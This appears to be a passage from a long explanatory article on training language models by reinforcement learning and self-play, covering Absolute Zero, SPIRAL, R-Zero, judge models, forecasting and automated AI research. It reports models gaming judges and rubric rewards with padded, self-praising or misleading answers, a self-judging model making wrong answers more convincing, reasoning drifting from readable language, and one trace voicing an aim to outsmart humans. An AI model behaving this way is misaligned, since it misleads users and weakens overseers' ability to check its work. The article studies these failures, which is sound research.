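| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training questions, but lowered pass@256. On AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't.

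Distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new ability.

One objection is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many attempts give it more chances to be lucky. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that training then helps at every value of k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the answers themselves. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The sample is small, but lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the programming results,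 because the code had to pass a full set of tests.

Whether an ability counts as "already there" also depends on how many attempts one allows. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write any given proof. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant game by chance, and nobody thinks it already knew how to play Go. The finding is informative because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

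Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. The best-known example is ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, which continues reinforcement learning for much longer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some hard programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model. The largest model in their main experiments was less than a twentieth the size of R1-Zero.

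### The evidence from 2026

Newer work has reproduced the trade-off and begun to explain it. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer 85% of the time. Training then does nothing to preserve the rare solution, and updates from other problems can eliminate it. A version of the training designed to protect these problems kept more of them solvable, but it was tested on only one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

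*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that a method that learns only from final answers may, in the worst case, need exponentially many answers to improve much on its base model. The worst case isn't typical, but this is a reason to doubt that more computing will always be enough.

Rewarding intermediate steps can help a model learn to produce answers that it rarely produces at first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that produced a target sequence about 0.5% of the time. Training with a single reward at the end failed, but rewarding each correct step raised the rate to nearly 50%. In another task, step-by-step rewards raised accuracy above 90%, and the model combined partial solutions into valid ones that differed from its earlier training examples. But someone had to know the steps to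 reward them, as OpenAI's team did when they designed the reward for Dota. Another option is to order the problems from easy to hard, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes and which worked for Generals.io.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. Qu tested this idea on artificial tasks with three small models and distinguishes three situations. In one, the model already solves the whole problem sometimes, and reinforcement learning makes it do so more often, which is what Yue and colleagues mostly observed.

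In the second situation, the model can carry out every step but can't yet put them together. Greater consistency can then amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the long task about once in five attempts, without having learned any new steps.

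In the third situation, the model lacks a necessary skill, so it has no successful attempts at that step to learn from. Qu sees extra training between pretraining and reinforcement learning as a way to prepare the model for practice. That training needs material that contains the missing skill, and for now much of that material comes from people.

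## Language models that set their own tasks

People wrote most of the questions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on, and a model needs harder ones as it improves. Self-play provides this increasing difficulty in Go. Several research groups have tried to get the same effect by having a language model write its own exercises as the "proposer" and then attempt them as the "solver".

### Exercises that Python can mark

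Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in both roles. Each exercise consists of a short program in the Python language, an input, and the output that the program produces from it. Hiding different parts gives three types of task:

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | The program and an output | An input that produces it |
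| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

For the first two types, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the recorded answer is correct even if the model could not have worked it out. The system discards programs that crash, use packages that might damage the computer, or give different outputs on two runs. To encourage variety, the system gives the proposer several earlier exercises and tells it to write something different. The whole collection grew from a single program that returns its input.

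One program the model wrote takes a list of numbers and a target. It keeps a running total of the list, looks for a total that exceeds an earlier one by the target, and returns the earlier one. Python ran the program on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver then had to find an input that gives 1. It tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After more failures, it tried the list 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The running totals are then 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

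The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1

reward = 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, r is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. One success in eight would earn it 0.875, and seven would earn it 0.125. The proposer does best with tasks the solver can only just manage, and earns nothing for tasks that are impossible or that the solver always gets right. Training updates the same network on both roles, and the updated network writes the next tasks.

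### Scores against models trained on human questions

Zhao and colleagues compared the result with models that had been trained on human-written questions. All started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Human-written training examples | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
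| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero has the best average, but it leads by only 0.3 points on coding, and the models that practised on human mathematics questions beat it at mathematics. Because the models started from different versions of Qwen, such small margins don't show that self-set tasks are better than human ones. More surprisingly, its own coding exercises raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points, while models that practised on human-written coding questions gained an average of only 0.65.

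Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points at 14 billion. All had already learned Python and mathematics from human text in pretraining.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examines whether Absolute Zero adds ability or only consistency, using the many-attempts test that Yue and colleagues had applied to ordinary reinforcement learning. The base models again overtook the trained ones when both were allowed many attempts, but the lead was not statistically significant. The proposer's questions got harder during training.

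Zhao and colleagues also reported some worrying outputs. In a version based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one reasoning trace included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they call an "uh-oh moment". One such sentence is weak evidence that a small model has that aim, but the team concludes that this kind of training still needs human oversight, even if people no longer choose the tasks.

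### From poker to mathematics

Games are another source of endless tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three zero-sum games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and each game's rules determined the winner.

The skill transferred to mathematics. After training on all three games, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged 39.7%.

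The team had another language model look for habits that appear in both settings. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but 28% of the mathematics solutions. These counts don't prove that the habits caused the higher scores.

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably made the model better at using what it had learned from text. The results for more heavily trained models fit this explanation. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

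An improving opponent mattered. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, it kept winning about half its games against recent versions of itself.

When one network is trained to play both sides, part of the reward reflects the player's seat and not the quality of the reasoning, because whoever moves first in a game like tic-tac-toe has an advantage. SPIRAL corrects for this by subtracting the average reward for that game and seat from each result. In an experiment without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests dropped.

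### Breaking software and repairing it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that systems like Absolute Zero can't acquire knowledge beyond what the model and its environment already contain. In their thought experiment, a person who could only run Python programs would eventually know the language very well but would learn nothing about the software that people have built with it. Their own system, developed mainly at Meta, practises on real software projects.

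As proposer, the model explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It breaks the software by deleting code or undoing an old change, then weakens the tests so they miss the bug. As solver, it gets the broken project and the test changes that would expose the bug, which specify what the code should do. The system accepts a bug only if tests that used to pass now fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. It restores the original test files before checking a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix.

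This training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The model consistently scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The training still relied heavily on human work, because people had written the software, its tests and the record of past changes.

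When the instructions only asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned little from fixing them. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the code worked best. The researchers therefore had to specify what makes a good exercise.

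### Proofs in place of tests

Software tests cover only some cases. A program could pass three sorting tests by storing the three correct outputs, and a solver rewarded for this would learn to do it again. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) replaces tests with formal verification. The proposer writes a specification, such as that the output must be in ascending order. The solver writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A checker called Verus accepts or rejects the proof, much as Lean does in mathematics.

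A model with 3 billion parameters, starting from specifications adapted from human-written problems, learned to solve 25.3% of one set of unfamiliar problems on the first attempt. A version that practised only on the original specifications solved 11.0%. On another set, the scores were 16.2% and 11.0%. The paper's largest gain, from 3.8% to 36.8%, comes from models that practised on the test problems themselves, though without seeing solutions.

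When Wilf and colleagues removed the checker and let the solver train on all its answers, right or wrong, its first-attempt scores fell by more than half. Frequent updates also helped. The model solved 21.0% of its practice problems when it received 1,000 new questions in one batch, and 42.3% when the same number was spread over five rounds.

As with Lean, a careless specification can still accept a useless answer. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

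### Doing the task before setting it

Good tasks are harder to write when they take many steps. A proposer that has only read a description of a house may ask the solver to fetch an apple that isn't there. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) addressed this by making the proposer carry out each task itself first. The proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a task and completes it, saving the state of the environment at the end and after any useful intermediate step.

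The solver then starts from the same point. It earns 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise earns the fraction of intermediate steps it completed. For example, it might earn two thirds for finding the apple and picking it up but failing to deliver it. With partial credit, the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt failed, which it couldn't with right-or-wrong marking.

The team tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), science tasks (ScienceWorld) and tasks using simulated apps (AppWorld). These are the success rates in per cent, for a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and a 4-billion-parameter one on the others:

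| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Self-set tasks | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Self-set, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-written tasks still worked better, but only by three points on AppWorld, whose developers took five months to create its tasks and data. Using both worked best, although the extra training may account for some of that advantage.

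On AppWorld, the solver reached only 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them. Having the proposer carry out the tasks first raised this to 45.8%, and the intermediate steps accounted for the rest of the gain. People built the simulated environments, which the system could reset any number of times.

### When the model votes on the answer

*R-Zero* (2025) has no checker. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. *R-Zero* reports that three rounds of this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. In a later comparison in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero scored 49.1% in mathematics and Absolute Zero scored 46.4%, so voting can work well for a while.

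Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. Training will reinforce 12, the most common answer. If the right answer is 15, the solver gets worse. The challenger's reward makes such mistakes more likely, because the reward is highest when half the answers agree and falls as more of them agree.

The researchers checked the labels against a stronger model's answers and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat. Chengsong Huang, one of R-Zero's developers, acknowledged that the problem is fundamental to this kind of training. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar decline, from 72% to 61%, in a system that generates its own questions about images.

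Some of the questions have no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to assess 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver's answers moderately agree, but this filter increased the share of invalid questions, probably because a question with a missing number produces scattered answers, as a difficult question does.

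The researchers then trained one model on a set of 1,273 questions and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. They conclude from the comparison that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. Repairing them this way requires a much stronger model, which a system at the frontier wouldn't have.

### Why the questions stop helping

Even valid questions can become repetitive. R-Zero penalises similar wording, but only among questions in the same batch. The challenger can therefore repeat questions from earlier batches, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. Li and colleagues measured both kinds of repetition and found that they increased even as the penalty for repetition fell. R-Zero's scores typically stopped rising or fell after about three rounds.

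Their remedy stores earlier questions and translates each into a short program, so that it can compare solution methods instead of wording. With this change, the model's average mathematics score kept rising for five rounds, from 42.6% to 52.6%.

Questions can also look varied or difficult just because they are long. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions first fell and then appeared to recover, but only because the questions became much longer. Giving the system a small set of human examples kept length and variety stable. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that restricting which words the proposer could use kept the questions varied.

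These studies measured the repetition and the padding, but their cause is less certain. *Vocabulary Dropout* hypothesizes that the rules of a game keep self-play productive, while questions in ordinary language have no comparable check. A checker may not be enough, though, since the one-line bugs in Wei and colleagues' experiment were valid but gave the model poor practice. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once the model has learned what it can from its questions, further training resembles copying its own answers.

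Not every system has levelled off. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that average accuracy was still improving in the fifth round. However, five rounds give little indication of what would happen after fifty.

Rewarding the proposer for suitable difficulty has made surprisingly little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score fell by just 1.4 points. Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's reward to favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time, and accuracy dropped slightly. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding bugs for their difficulty was hardly better than rewarding any valid bug. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy and carries too little information about what made a bug hard.

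In Go, playing well and setting hard problems are the same skill, but a language model that gets better at repairing software may still be poor at inventing hard bugs to repair.

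## Writing and conversation without a checker

In Absolute Zero, a language model set itself exercises that could be checked by running Python. But no program can reliably decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation suits its reader, so developers who train a model on such tasks have to replace the win signal with an approximation.

### Four substitutes

The most familiar substitute is a judge model trained on human preferences. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a network learns to give scores that predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores R(a) and R(b), the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

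1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

so a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The judge can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this score a proxy, because even a well-trained judge's scores only correlate with what users want.

Developers can also write a list of criteria for each question and have a language model check the answer against each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

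A cheaper option is to have the model judge its own answers. The last substitute for a checker computes a reward from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, without judging the answers.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Training against an imperfect judge can raise the score while making the answers worse. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge model compared each attempt with what the person had said, and rewarded it for having a similar meaning and leaving nothing out. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two people then compared the model's lines with the real ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the more natural and appropriate.

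| Training | Share of comparisons won against real human lines |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Reward from the judge | 0% |
| Imitating real conversations | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real line more probable | 49.75% |

Training against the judge had led the model to write long, over-accommodating replies full of needless detail. The test covered only 100 samples, but a drop from 36.5% to zero is too large to be due to chance. This judge also had the real reply for comparison, which a judge of open-ended writing usually lacks.

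Lists of criteria can fail in a similar way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions. Its score on detailed lists of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model applied both sets of criteria. When told only "My baby has a fever", the medical model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

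The cause was largely that the reward added up points for separate criteria, so a model could miss the crucial decision and make up the points with easy extras. When the researchers edited answers to test the reward, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. They then grouped the criteria, gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, and added conditions that void a group. This raised the model's score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below its starting score.

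A better judge helps too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using a judge to score its answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even then, graders who didn't see the lists preferred the untrained model's answers. The lists rewarded completeness and left out other things that matter, such as keeping to the point.

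The outcome depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, graders without a list almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks. But *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that models learn tricks in writing too, appending explanations and praise of their own work. These additions were about seven times as long under a judge that gave each text a single score as under one that compared two texts.

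### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines self-play with a judge model. As in Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles, the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes instructions, and the judge scores the Solver's responses to each one. The Solver trains with GRPO, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the Solver's average score, so its reward rises when the Solver handles an instruction badly. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the Challenger from writing gibberish.

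In some runs the game still degenerated. With one judge, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help. So the team added a second reward, for which a copy of the original model gives each exchange up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction, a response that covers the core of the question, and a style the user will probably like. Both roles receive this reward, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The team found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

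None of the seven points is for correctness. In one published exchange, the Challenger asks for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. The Solver's design is well organised, but it gives the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times.

The team tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chat models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the final grading. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time, tie a third and lose a third.

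| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality reward | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% |
| Existing instructions, then self-play with the quality reward | 43.1% |

Self-play therefore did about as well as training on existing instructions, and improved results slightly when used after that training. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation, which resembles what the Challenger writes, but performance fell on a set of typical chatbot requests.

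"Data-free" here means that nobody supplied the instructions, but the judge had still learned from preference data. The choice of judge also mattered, because with an earlier one, rewards rose but AlpacaEval results did not improve. Kuba and colleagues conclude that without a checker, the quality of the judge limits how good the model can become.

### G-Zero's hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to remove that limit by doing without a judge in training. A Proposer model writes a request and a short hint about how to answer it well. The request might be for a resignation email, and the hint might be to thank the manager for specific experiences. A second model, the Generator, first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the Generator can see the hint:

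δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token given the request) − log P(token given the request and the hint)]

If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.475, δ is about 0.05. When the request is easy or the hint is empty, the Generator would have written much the same thing without the hint, so δ is close to zero. The Proposer's reward is δ, minus penalties for long hints and for requests that resemble others in the batch.

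The Generator then answers each request with and without the hint, and trains to favour the hinted answer when it sees only the request. For this step the team keeps only the half of the pairs with the lower δ. A very large shift may mean that the hint revealed the answer, and training on such a pair could push the model too far from its normal writing.

The weakness is that δ measures how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. A hint to write the email in rhyme, or one containing a false fact, would also make the plain version less probable. The team's mathematical guarantee assumes that the hinted answers are usually better. Whether they are depends on what the Proposer learned about good advice from human text, and on a human-written prompt that lists kinds of task and gives two worked examples.

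These are the results after two rounds for two models with 8 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. The IFEval row gives one of the test's four measures.

| Test | What graded it | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | A larger Qwen model | 8.94 | 8.47 | 24.12 | 27.86 |
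| IFEval | Fixed rules | 43.07 | 43.81 | 58.41 | 59.52 |
| AIME 2024 | Known answers | 10.42 | 11.15 | 5.94 | 6.77 |
| AIME 2025 | Known answers | 7.19 | 12.40 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Qwen gained an average of 1.5 points across the seven measures, and Llama gained 1.1. On conversation, the kind of task the method was designed for, one model improved and the other got slightly worse. The largest gain was in mathematics, where a checker exists. G-Zero used no judge during training but needed one to grade the conversations. No people rated the answers in this study or in Kuba and colleagues'.

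### When judging is easier than writing

The case for optimism is that a judge doesn't need to be able to write well. Many people can recognise a good speech that they couldn't have written. If a model can pick out the best of its sixteen attempts, it can learn to write at that level more often.

Some evidence supports this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models agree with human graders of medical and scientific answers about as well as human graders agree with each other. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of annotators preferred a model trained on written criteria to the untrained model in 50.7% of comparisons and preferred the untrained model in 8.7%, with the rest tied. The annotators were few and not experts, so they might have missed substantive errors.

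Judging an answer stops being easier than producing one when a wrong answer can look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems with little room for reasoning, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models as well. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers.

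Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, since it still accepted 72% of wrong ones. Making it commit to its own answer before using the answer it was judging cut that rate to 1.2%. But this works only when a question has one right answer, and two good poems on the same subject won't match.

When the model could reason at length, it got most problems right and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to about nine points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest on tasks the model can't yet do, which are the ones a self-improving system would need to practise.

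Judge models are also less reliable where people disagree. In *CPO* (2025), which covers role-playing conversations, the best judge model matched the human choice 73.9% of the time when all five annotators agreed, and less often as agreement fell.

### Would a model drift into its own dialect?

Another objection is that self-play in language resembles life in an isolated community. People left alone with a chess set for years would probably end up playing much like strong players elsewhere, because bad strategies lose. But they would also develop their own dialect, because conversation isn't won or lost. Their opinions might harden too, since they would keep hearing the same arguments. By this reasoning, a model that learns from its own conversation will become harder to understand and more confident in its mistakes.

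A fixed judge prevents part of this, because it has learned from ordinary language and will normally give low scores to answers in a private code. A model can still drift towards whatever the judge overrates, but others may still be able to understand the results. Anyone who knows Python could read the Solver's code, and models that had taken no part in the training accepted wrong answers from Zhou's model. The worry about hardening mistakes is better supported, since Zhou's model came to accept nearly everything it wrote.

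The judge also protects only the text it scores. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that, like R1-Zero, get no reward for how they write their reasoning. They proved that rewarding only the final answer lets the reasoning drift without limit from human language, while imitating a fixed set of texts keeps the drift within a finite bound.

To test whether reasoning becomes harder to read in practice, the researchers also trained three small models on school mathematics. They measured readability by having other models read part of the reasoning and guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. Models from separate training runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning, as if each had begun to develop its own dialect. Qwen could already solve many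 of the problems, and its reasoning hardly drifted. The three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and their reasoning stayed fairly readable, but the pattern suggests that reasoning drifts when a model learns something new.

The dialect argument is strongest when the judge is trained too, because then nothing outside the system fixes what words mean. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier experiments in which programs trained together invented their own codes or changed the meanings of words. G-Zero is closer to this situation than Language Self-Play because its reward depends on two models that are both learning, and each round it measures drift from a fresh copy of the Generator instead of the original. Two rounds are too few to show whether small shifts add up.

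A little outside information may be enough to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own answers improved at first, but its accuracy later collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the task. Supplying the known answer for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. For writing, the nearest equivalent is to keep retraining the judge on new human opinions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but the benefit shrinks with each round of retraining.

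### Forecasts and delayed answers

A forecast can't be checked when a model makes it, but it can be checked once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, the score gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.30.

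Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used this as a reward in *Do Your Own Research*. They collected more than 2,100 questions with known outcomes from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model could search the web, but only for material published before each question's cutoff date. Training made its stated probabilities 30–40% better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the events happened. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference is too small to call a win, but matching the larger model at that cost is impressive.

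AI forecasters have nearly caught up with skilled people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a human lead of 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant.

Using past questions avoids the wait, but Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the model may have read the outcomes in pretraining. New events keep providing fresh questions, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes generating many of them from the daily news. Questions about the distant future still take a long time to mark. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good the reasoning behind a forecast was, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and Xu et al.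 warn that rewarding forecasts by their outcomes can teach a model to rationalise whatever occurred.

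## AI research

An experiment in AI research can finish within minutes. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, so an AI system can write the code, run the experiment and read the result without a laboratory. An intelligence explosion would depend on AI doing this work well, including the parts that are hard to score.

Suppose a team wants language models to learn mathematics from fewer examples. Someone has to decide that this is a better use of the next six months than the alternatives. The team then has to choose experiments, interpret the results and decide when to give up on an idea. It also has to do a lot of tuning, such as making the training code faster or finding the settings that give the lowest error.

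| Part of the work | What shows that it went well | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured number | A program computes the number | Minutes to days |
| Choosing experiments | The final result, after many experiments | Days to months |
| Recognising a question worth asking | Other researchers' opinions, and what the answer leads to | Often years |

Tuning is the only part of AI research with something close to an automatic checker, and even there chance can make a useless change look good. No program can tell whether a research question was worth asking. Choosing experiments resembles choosing moves in Go, where a single result is the only feedback on some 200 decisions. A team can at least save a half-trained model and try several changes from the same point, as AlphaZero's search tries several moves from the same board position.

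### The price of a trial

AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games in three days. If an AI experiment cost $100 and took an hour, the same number of experiments would cost $490 million and take about 560 years to run one after another.

Running the experiments in parallel would save time but not money. AlphaGo Zero generated its games in batches of 25,000. In batches of that size, 4.9 million hour-long experiments would take 196 hours, or about eight days. But at $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a $100 experiment would use 40 chips for that hour, so each batch would need a million chips. Results from one experiment also can't guide the others in the same batch.

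The size of the experiments matters more. OpenRSI, a project that is building large tests for AI research agents, lists a sample task that takes 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the same price per chip, the totals would be:

| Assumed experiment | Cost of one | Cost of 4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| One chip for one minute | $0.04 | $200,000 |
| 40 chips for one hour | $100 | $490 million |
| 20,864 chip-hours | $52,000 | $256 billion |

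A thousand chips could match AlphaGo Zero's number of trials in about three and a half days if each trial were a one-minute experiment on a tiny model. But an improvement in a tiny model may disappear in a large one, so it eventually has to be tested in a large, expensive run.

A language model doing research shouldn't need millions of trials, because it has read thousands of papers about what worked, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. But the model has to make good use of a few expensive experiments, which AlphaGo Zero never had to do.

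### Improving a number

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, works on problems where a program can score every attempt. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the code that scores the results. Gemini language models propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, keeps a varied collection of the best ones and includes some of them in the prompts for further edits. Unlike AlphaZero's network, the language models don't learn during this process, and the progress accumulates in the collection of programs.

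AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to generate code, found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a piece of Gemini's own training code, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

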